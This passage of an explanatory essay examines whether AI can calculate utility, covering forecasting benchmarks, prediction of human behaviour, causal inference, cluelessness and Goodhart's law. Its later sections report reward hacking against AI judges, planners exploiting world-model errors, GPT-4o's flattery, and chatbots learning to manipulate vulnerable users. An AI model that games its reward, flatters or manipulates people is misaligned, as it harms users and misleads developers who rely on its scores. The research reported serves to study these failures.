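The program sets the gate for an hour, takes new readings and starts again. This is Bentham's calculation with a learned forecast in place of the legislator's guesses. The utility in step 3 could come from a reward model or a wellbeing predictor.

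Even with a perfect forecast, the program may be unable to find the best plan. With three settings to choose from each hour, a day has 3^24 possible sequences, or about 282 billion. If the situation is always one of a few thousand known states, the program doesn't need to try them all. It can find the best setting for each state in the last hour, use those answers to find the best settings for the hour before, and work back to the present. But 50 yes-or-no facts about a village allow about a million billion states. The program often can't observe the whole situation either. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in that case is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Few computer scientists expect a fast method that works every time, though many cases are easy.

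Practical planning programs therefore take shortcuts and give up any guarantee of finding the best plan. A program that simulates only one day ignores a water shortage in August. One that runs 100 simulations has about a 90% chance of missing a flood that occurs in 1 case in 1,000. One that treats all households with the same income alike overlooks the household with a dialysis machine in the cellar.

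### How errors grow

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It predicts two steps in a row correctly about 90% of the time, but all 20 steps only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% accuracy per step, it predicts all 20 correctly about 82% of the time. Reaching 90% over 20 steps would take about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Some mistakes matter far more than others, though. A wrong guess about who sits next to Ana on the bus spoils nothing later, while a wrong guess about whether the bus company goes bankrupt spoils everything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general result, in which each step multiplies the existing error by up to L. Suppose the reservoir model adds at most 1 cm of new error every hour. After 20 hours, the total is at most 1 + L + L² + … + L^19 cm:

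| L | Largest error after 20 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 cm |
| 1.0 | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 187 cm |

A lake with a wide spillway returns to its usual level after a disturbance, so L is below 1 and old errors fade. A rumour spreading through a crowd is more like the last row, where errors grow. Better measurement helps little in such cases. If errors double every week, making the initial measurements 1,000 times more accurate extends a useful forecast by only ten weeks.

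Researchers have several ways to slow this growth. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes short simulations that start from real observations, and hierarchical models that predict in large steps and fill in the detail separately. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains 100 models side by side instead of the usual handful, which gives a better estimate of a long forecast's uncertainty. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one kind of world model produced badly corrupted predictions by the hundredth step in all three robot tasks shown from one test suite, and a new training method greatly reduced the drift. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no known remedy eliminates the problem. A planner that searches extensively also tends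 to find the options that its model overrates.

A forecaster can avoid feeding predictions back into a model by predicting the final outcome directly. Most tests of forecasting ask for this.

### Public events

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both give probabilities for events such as a rise in an economic statistic. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101.

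By July 2026, AI systems had more or less caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table for questions drawn from data series.

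Good Judgment disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that keep updating their forecasts. ForecastBench also shows entrants the current prediction market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters hadn't either, so parity on those questions may mean little more than that both groups roughly match the market.

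Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which bots and people forecast at the same time, so the bots aren't compared with old human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he called them close.

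AI systems now forecast many public questions about as well as the best human forecasters. This helps anyone who wants to calculate utility, since a council can't hire a team of superforecasters for every drainage project. But questions in forecasting contests usually resolve within months, and a council also cares about rare disasters and distant effects.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested both with simulated worlds, including cities from an open-source version of *SimCity*. A computer can replay one city 1,000 times with different random events, so the true probability of a disaster can be estimated accurately. For rare events with an average true probability of 1.5%, the 24 language models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If a disaster with a 1.5% probability would reduce utility by 1,000 units, a wall that prevents it is worth 15 units, but a council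 that trusted these forecasts would value it at 50 to 300. More capable models overestimated less, and the researchers had set the models to reason as little as possible, so the best current systems may do better.

The models were also too confident about the distant future. In a strategy game, outcomes should have exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 25% of the time. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, they did so 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same failure in forecasts of historical measles cases in the US.

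*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months. Robbins's remark about inventions and the railway still applies to a council planning a road for the 2040s.

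### How people respond

A council also needs to know how people will react to what it does. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a general model of human choice. They trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than existing psychological models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed the story around a task. This is impressive, but a typical experiment asks people to press one of a few buttons many times under fixed rules, which is unlike responding to a new bus route.

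Predicting the results of social-science experiments is closer to what the council needs, because an experiment measures the effect of an action. Researchers show a message to some people and not to others, and the treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with 476 such effects and asked GPT-4 to answer as a sample of Americans would. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4 predicted the effects at least as accurately as human forecasters did.

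That is strong evidence that a language model can predict which messages work better, but weaker evidence that it can predict how large their effects are, since the correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were three times too large. The council needs the size of each effect to compare a bus with a drain.

The experiments also measured what people said in a survey. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared three models with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Models whose simulated answers looked more like real people's were hardly any better at estimating treatment effects, and choosing a model or prompt for its realism sometimes made the estimates worse. This mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes. The models seemed to predict people's behaviour from their attitudes, as if every resident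 who liked a leaflet about the bus would then ride it.

Simulated populations also misrepresent how much people differ. Powdthavee's simulated life-satisfaction ratings varied too little within income groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) finds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

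Giving models more information about each person has improved predictions in some studies but not in others. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models given a person's full set of past answers scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. Long interviews seem to be more useful. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which models based on interviews scored 0.83 on a general survey of attitudes, where 1 means that a model matches people's answers as well as people match their own earlier answers. Models given only demographics scored 0.74. The best score on games played for money was 0.66, which again suggests that behaviour is harder to predict than opinion.

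### Individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge was the first large test of how well machine learning predicts life outcomes. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, from survey data on thousands of American children from birth to age 9. The best R² for grades was 0.19, even though the data included 12,942 variables per child. The winning models did only slightly better than a regression on four variables.

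To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

Expected squared error = variation among people who look identical in the data + squared error in estimating those people's average

No learning method can reduce the first part, called irreducible error, without new information. One girl, Bella, had a stable childhood but was struggling at school by 15. Her father had died after the last survey the models could use, and her mother had become depressed. A boy, Charles, reported an average grade of 1.75, though the best model had predicted 3.15. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother ordered him back upstairs.

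Asking more questions might capture some of these differences, such as the help of the elderly neighbour who got another child ready for school every morning. But more questions also make the second part, learning error, harder to reduce. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there are far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so for almost every combination a model has to guess the average outcome from people who differ from it in many ways.

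Grades were not unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and R² was typically only 0.01 higher than for a regression on a single fact. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (0.53) and height (0.62).

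Since Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families, larger datasets might have been expected to help. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), researchers treated events in Danish government records like words in a sentence and trained a model called life2vec on them, using the same kind of network as language models. It predicted deaths better than earlier methods on the same data. A harder test came from the Netherlands, where 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report these F1 scores:

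| Data and method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Government records, best model (decision trees) | 0.59 |
| Government records, life2vec or a language model | 0.57 |
| Survey, only what people said about their plans for children | 0.64 |
| Survey, best model | 0.76 |

The training data covered 4 million people in the government records and fewer than 1,000 in the survey. Births were more common in the survey, which raises the survey models' scores, but the best survey model also made smaller errors than the records model when both made predictions for the same people. People's answers about what they planned to do were more useful for prediction than millions of records of what others had done.

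Chance also limited how accurate the predictions could be. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that even an ideal model would score between 0.86 and 0.96. The best models score well below that, so either they lack important information or chance plays a larger part than in the simulation.

The most hopeful recent result comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained further on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. It correctly predicted both a person's next life event and their age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best older method. Most of that gain was in timing, since it predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the older method. Some events are also easy to predict, such as the end of military service once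 it has started. Although the model clearly outperforms its rivals, it wouldn't have predicted the death of Bella's father.

These errors matter less to a government that only needs averages than to a program that decides which family gets a social worker.

### What would an action change?

Suppose the village has 50 healthy residents, who rate their lives 8, and 50 ill ones, who rate theirs 5. An existing bus carries 40 of the healthy residents and 10 of the ill ones, and riding it doesn't affect anyone's satisfaction.

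- Riders' average: (40 × 8 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 7.4
- Other residents' average: (10 × 8 + 40 × 5) / 50 = 5.6

A wellbeing predictor that has no data on who is ill will be more accurate if it predicts 1.8 points more for bus riders. But if the council concluded that riding adds 1.8 points and gave everyone a bus pass, nobody would become more satisfied. Health is a confounder because it affects both who rides and how satisfied people are.

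A randomised trial solves this by tossing a coin for each resident to decide who gets a pass. Each half of the village then has about 25 healthy and 25 ill people, and the halves are also similar, on average, in every unrecorded respect. Any large difference in satisfaction between them is probably due to the pass.

Researchers use causal machine learning to look for the same answer in ordinary records. One method, double machine learning, uses each resident's health to predict their chance of riding (80% if healthy, 20% if ill) and, separately, their life satisfaction (8 if healthy, 5 if ill). It then checks whether people who ride more than predicted are also more satisfied than predicted. In the village they aren't, so the method correctly estimates that riding has no effect. With hundreds of possible confounders, flexible models can do this better than a regression whose form a researcher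 chose in advance.

If nobody recorded who was ill, the method would return the wrong answer, 1.8, and records from a million more people would only make that answer more precise. Researchers have to use knowledge from outside the data to argue that they have measured every important confounder.

The case for using machine learning within trials is stronger. Suppose half the residents are ill, and passes raise their satisfaction by 0.6 points but do nothing for healthy residents. A trial would find an average effect of 0.3, and a causal forest, a method that looks for groups that respond differently, could discover that the passes should go to the ill. But if ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the trial needs about 700 people with passes and 700 without just to have a good chance of detecting the average effect. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*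 proposes using model predictions in trials to supplement people's real answers, not replace them.

Randomised trials also have limits. A council can't build a drain that serves only a random half of a village's residents, so researchers would have to randomise whole villages. An effect measured when 50 people have bus passes may shrink when everyone has one and the buses are full. Most trials also end within a few years, so they can't measure effects that appear later.

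Forecasts have the same problem with confounding. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The correct answer may well be yes even if electing Democrats does no harm, because a bad economy can turn voters against a Republican president and then continue after the election. Alexander suggests that an AI could make a separate forecast for every combination of background conditions, which for ten yes-or-no conditions means 1,024 forecasts. Like double machine learning, this removes confounding only from the conditions included.

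Simulated worlds allow a direct test, since a computer can replay the same moment with and without an intervention. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, models predicted infections in an epidemic after part of the population was vaccinated. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without any vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations. When Lee and colleagues revealed one true fact about the future of a strategy game, the models usually moved related forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts got no better. Frontier language models scored highest overall in *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which adds known effects to simulated data and tests predictions of how a series will respond to a change.

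Language models can therefore predict some effects of actions, perhaps partly because their training data describes many experiments. They are much better at predicting an effect's direction than its size, a weakness that also appeared in their prices for hotel rooms and clean rivers.

### Consequences beyond any forecast

Even the best trial covers only a tiny part of what an action leads to. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts can have consequences on this scale because who gets born depends on the exact moment of conception. A new bus changes when people get home, and therefore which children they have. Those children and their descendants then affect everyone they meet. Lenman concludes that we have no idea which acts have the best consequences overall,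 and that it is implausible to base morality on something we know so little about.

The unforeseeable effects probably don't cancel out, although the usual reply is that they do. Suppose a decision leads to a million later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of utility. Their total will typically be about 1,000 units above or below zero. If the drain's foreseeable advantage over the bus is 1 unit, the chance that it turns out better in the end is only about 50.04%.

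The reply works better for expected utility. The later effects are as likely to be good as bad, so their expected total is zero, and the drain is still better by 1. Lenman objects that not knowing the odds is no reason to treat them as equal, and that a reason based on such a small part of what matters is very weak. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends the reply for cases like this, which she calls simple cluelessness. For any story in which the drain leads to a future tyrant, there is an equally plausible one in which the bus does. It would be odd to favour either side when the evidence is so evenly matched, and because no other reason then opposes the drain, even a weak reason is enough to choose it.

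Greaves thinks a different kind of case is more serious. Paying for bed nets saves children from malaria. It may also increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. Either change could help or harm the economy, the environment and politics for generations. The reasons to expect benefits don't mirror the reasons to expect harms, so we have no grounds to assume that the long-term effects average zero. She calls this complex cluelessness. One well-informed person might estimate the total effect at +10 and another at −10, with no evidence that either is unreasonable.

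Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose in such cases. One is to use a best guess anyway, which lets the calculation go ahead, but the result may depend entirely on a hunch. Another is to prefer an action only if it is better on every reasonable estimate. With estimates from −10 to +10, neither buying the nets nor keeping the money would be better, and making the nets slightly cheaper wouldn't change that. Ana's choice between law and music follows the same pattern. A third is to count only the effects we can foresee, which is practical but gives up the aim of doing the most good overall.

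Some people look instead for actions whose long-term effects are easier to predict, such as preventing human extinction. Moore suggested that effects fade with time, which may be true of a drain's effect on property prices but not of its effect on who gets born.

Better forecasting could help with complex cluelessness when it comes from uncertainty about ordinary facts. Researchers can study whether birth rates fall after child deaths do. A good model of population and income over the next thirty years might narrow the range of estimates from between −10 and +10 to between +2 and +6, in which case they would all favour the nets.

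Machine learning can do little to predict which particular people will be born, because small differences in starting conditions grow so quickly that more accurate measurements extend the forecast only slightly. If Greaves is right about simple cluelessness, calculating utility doesn't require these predictions.

Effects over several centuries are harder to set aside. A model could produce a figure for the year 2400, but nobody alive can check it, and a good record on questions that resolve in three months is little reason to trust it. If that figure could reasonably be positive or negative and is large enough to outweigh everything else, the council still has to decide what to do with a range of estimates that includes zero, even if short-term forecasts become more accurate.

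## What happens when a learned score becomes the target?

Once a council has forecasts and a way to score them, it would naturally pick the plan with the highest score. A plan that beats a thousand others probably wins both because it is good and because the model overrated it. The model's average accuracy across all plans is therefore a poor guide to how well this method works.

### The best of 1,000 plans

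Suppose software drafts 1,000 plans for the village and a model scores them. A plan's true value is its real effect on residents' utility, in whichever sense the council has chosen. True values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true value plus an error that follows the same bell curve and is independent of the true value.

1. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
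2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The winning plan's expected score is therefore 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.
3. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected true value is 2.3.

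Here are the same averages for smaller and larger searches:

| Number of plans | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The council gets half of what the score predicts, but it still gains by searching more. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if their estimates are right on average. Auctions have a similar problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The companies that most overestimated the oil were the most likely to win.

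If all the scores are equally reliable, the council can correct its expectations by halving every score, which doesn't change which plan wins. If some scores are less reliable than others, the council should reduce those more, and this can change the winner. Suppose a familiar drain scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and an untried scheme scores 4 with an error variance of 3. Multiplying each score by 1/(1 + error variance) gives 2.4 for the drain and 1 for the scheme, so the council should build the drain.

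### Errors with heavy tails

Under a bell curve, very large errors almost never happen. If errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, a long search will probably find one. In the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, half of the errors can lie between −1 and 1, yet the largest of 1,000 will typically be in the hundreds. If the council's errors follow this distribution, the higher-scoring of two plans has an expected true value of 0.24, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an expected true value of only 0.006. That is about the same as choosing at random, because the winner's score is almost entirely error.

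Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution decides which one occurs. The outcome also depends on how the error relates to the true value. In a case from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors tend to accompany low true values, and optimising the measure drives the true value towards zero.

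Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual penalty for departing from a language model's earlier behaviour can fail to limit the damage when errors in the learned score have heavy tails. If some absurd response scores a million, a model that gives it once in 100,000 conversations raises its average score by 10, yet incurs almost no penalty because it otherwise behaves as before. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, relaxing the penalty keeps increasing true value. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to true value.

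### Experiments on reward models

Testing this with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised against a small model and checked the results with the large one. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n responses, the real gain fitted this formula:

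R = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the language model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The formula came from searches of up to 1,000 responses and correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can make a score too optimistic but cannot make true value fall. The fall must therefore come from another kind of error. One plausible source is a feature that usually accompanies quality but stops doing so at extremes. For example, longer answers may be more helpful up to a page and less helpful after that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train no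 separate reward model.

The problem persists with newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a weaker AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge not used in training graded the model on separate questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A model can easily satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" by using the same bulleted opening for every answer, whatever the content.

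*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar result for stories. Language models were trained to write fiction that smaller AI judges would prefer, and a larger judge trained on Reddit votes rated the results. One model's rating rose to 803 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and then fell to 501. On the usual version of that scale, the larger judge would prefer a story from the higher-rated version about 85% of the time. In another run that the larger judge rated highly, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Someone who might agree with that rating after reading one story probably wouldn't after reading ten.

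### How much the remedies help

More accurate reward models help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then used them to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses. The largest real gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. Their theory treats the task as choosing among draws from a bell curve, much like the council's 1,000 plans. It also implies that the distance developers let a model move from its earlier behaviour should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

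Accuracy on a fixed test can also be a poor guide to how well a judge trains a writer. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before answering with judges that just named the better story. The reasoning judges were more accurate on stories written by people, but the non-reasoning judges trained the better writer in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate also trained a better writer than a later version of itself that was 82.3% accurate. All these rankings depend on the larger judge. A different model, comparing the two kinds of writer, preferred stories from those trained by non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. Using a larger judge helped more clearly, even when the judge was already bigger than the model it was training.

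Developers can also average several judges' scores, which cancels errors that the judges don't share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) treat J judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other as equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2. For the council's 1,000 plans, five such judges would raise the winner's expected true value from 2.3 to about 2.6, while five independent judges would raise it to about 3.0.

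In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, on maths problems, panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges and overstated quality much less. But disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that every judge makes. If all five overrate confidently worded answers, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel to detect the error.

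Another approach is to mark down options that the judges are unsure about. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes versions that use the panel's lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary selection on school maths problems got better and then worse as the number of candidate answers grew, but with a penalty for uncertainty it kept improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gets better results than ordinary selection by tuning how hard to optimise. Yang and colleagues dropped a random part of the criteria list at each training step, so that no single trick always worked. This raised the scores the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without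 the change.

Developers can also collect new labels on the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this four times with small models. The gap between score and real quality shrank but did not close, and most methods improved little after the third round.

The last option is to stop early. Gao and colleagues found that, in their experiments, a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour had little effect beyond that of stopping early. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while the same system with the right limit on its capability produces valuable results. The right limit is hard to find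 because no one can tell from the score being maximised when the real results have peaked.

### Planners that exploit the forecast

A planner can exploit errors in its world model as well as errors in the score. Suppose the records for the village's reservoir never include a gate opening and shutting every minute, and the model wrongly predicts that this makes water disappear. The mistake would never show up in forecasts of ordinary days, but a planner that searches every sequence of gate settings will find it and recommend this rapid switching before every storm.

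*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) studies this in mazes, where a planner may reach the goal in three steps instead of seven because its world model lets it pass through a wall. The usual remedy is to keep planners away from situations the model is unsure about, but this also stops them from finding good new plans. RENEW instead repairs the model by showing a labeller two imagined journeys from the parts of the maze where the model is least certain and asking which is more realistic. The wording matters because a labeller asked which journey was better might choose the one through the wall.

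With 1,600 such labels, accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the same number of labels evenly raised it to 93.2%. A program that knew the true maze supplied the labels, so human labelers would probably do worse, especially in settings less familiar than mazes. Few residents, for example, could say which of two imagined floods was more realistic. A planner may also find the errors that remain in about 3% of cases.

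### Raising the rating without improving the life

When a wellbeing rating is the target, a company can raise it without relying on errors in a model, for example by asking people how they feel just after its product has flattered them. OpenAI came close to this by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but the model had become so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

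Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured the same tendency in 11 models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that trained a model on those ratings would therefore be rewarding answers that make people less willing to repair their conflicts.

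A second way is to change expectations. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) studied more than 18,000 players of a phone game and found that their momentary happiness depended on how well they did compared with what they had expected. A health service could therefore raise its patients' ratings by persuading them to expect a slow recovery. If utility means pleasure, this may do some good, because the patients are less disappointed. If it means getting what they want, they are no better off, since they wanted to recover quickly.

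A third way to raise the score is to change who answers. If nine villagers rate their lives 7 and one rates hers 2, the average is 6.5. If she moves away because she can't afford the rent, the average rises to 7, though nobody's life has improved. A chatbot company's average rises in the same way when its unhappiest users close their accounts before the next survey.

### When a system changes what people want

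Preferences can change too. Suppose Ana values an evening of music at 5 and an evening on a gambling app at 1. After a month of clever notifications, she values music at 2 and the app at 8. Gambling every evening now suits her preferences better than music does, but by her old preferences she loses 4 points a night. An app that maximises the satisfaction of whatever she currently wants can score higher by causing this change, because gambling is easier for it to provide than music, and the 8 she now gives gambling is more than the 5 she used to give music.

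Ana's new preferences can't settle whether she is better off, because the question is whether acquiring them was good for her. Her old preferences can't always settle it either. If a teacher gets a child who hates reading to love it, few people would say the teacher harmed her. The council could ask whether Ana would have agreed to the change beforehand, whether she is glad of it after a break from the app, or whether she feels better during the day. These tests can give different answers, and choosing between them requires a view about what is good for people.

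A break from a product can show how much it has shaped people's wants. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) studied about 2,700 Facebook users and paid a random subset of them to leave the site for four weeks. The paid users' reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the Facebook app about 22% less than the rest of the group. Data on how much they used Facebook before the break would have overstated how much they wanted it afterwards.

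In experiments, training has also produced manipulation that looks deliberate. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, so an average over all users would hardly have changed. Real users may be harder to read than simulated ones, but chatbots in actual use also have far more conversations to learn from.

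### When a forecast changes the outcome

Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose 60 people would ride the village bus if it ran, and the council will run it only if the forecast is at least 40. If the forecast is 60, the council runs the bus and 60 people ride it, but if the forecast is 0, the council doesn't run it and nobody rides. Both forecasts are accurate, so the village can't use accuracy to decide which one it should want.

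Retraining the model on new data doesn't solve this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if people respond only weakly to the forecasts, repeated retraining settles on a forecast that matches the results it produces. That forecast may not lead to the best results. In the village, if the model starts by predicting 0, the bus stop will be empty every year and the model will go on predicting 0.

The dating site OkCupid measured the effect in 2014 by showing some users false match scores. When the site correctly told two people that they were a 30% match, a first message led to a real conversation 10% of the time. When it told other 30% matches that they were a 90% match, the rate was 17%. For pairs who really were a 90% match and were told so, the rate was 20%. Most of the apparent success of a high match score therefore came from showing people the score.

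A wellbeing predictor could change the outcome it predicts. If a school tells teachers that a pupil is likely to be unhappy, they may help her, leaving her better off and the forecast wrong. They may instead expect less of her and so make her unhappy, as predicted. A developer that judges the model only by its accuracy would count the second outcome as a success and the first as an error.

### Making wellbeing an official aim

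Some researchers want wellbeing to be an explicit aim of technology despite these problems. The *Annual Report 26* (2026) of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre lists among its research topics how best to write algorithms that optimise wellbeing. The law and technology scholar Sandra Wachter has a more specific proposal, described in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies*, which announced a seminar in November 2026. She would make happiness a third pillar of EU policy on AI, beside the current concerns with risk and innovation. Companies that want public subsidies would have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and governments would hold them to their predictions. The proposal focuses on three sources of happiness from psychology, namely autonomy, a sense of competence and relationships with others.

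Using three measures is sensible because a trick that raises one may lower another. A chatbot that makes people dependent on it might raise their ratings of companionship but should lower their ratings of autonomy, if they notice the dependence. A company could still meet its target by predicting very little, or by surveying only the users who stay. Governments could prevent such selective surveying by randomly choosing who gets the product first and following everyone, including those who give it up. The product could still change its users' expectations or the way they answer.

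Facebook's experience shows how a measure can fail to capture the aim behind it. In January 2018 the company said it would promote "meaningful social interactions", citing research on wellbeing. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, the formula gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Angry posts attract many comments, and the company's own researchers warned that the formula was rewarding outrage. The *Washington Post* reported that when Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and were no less active.

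### Compared with what?

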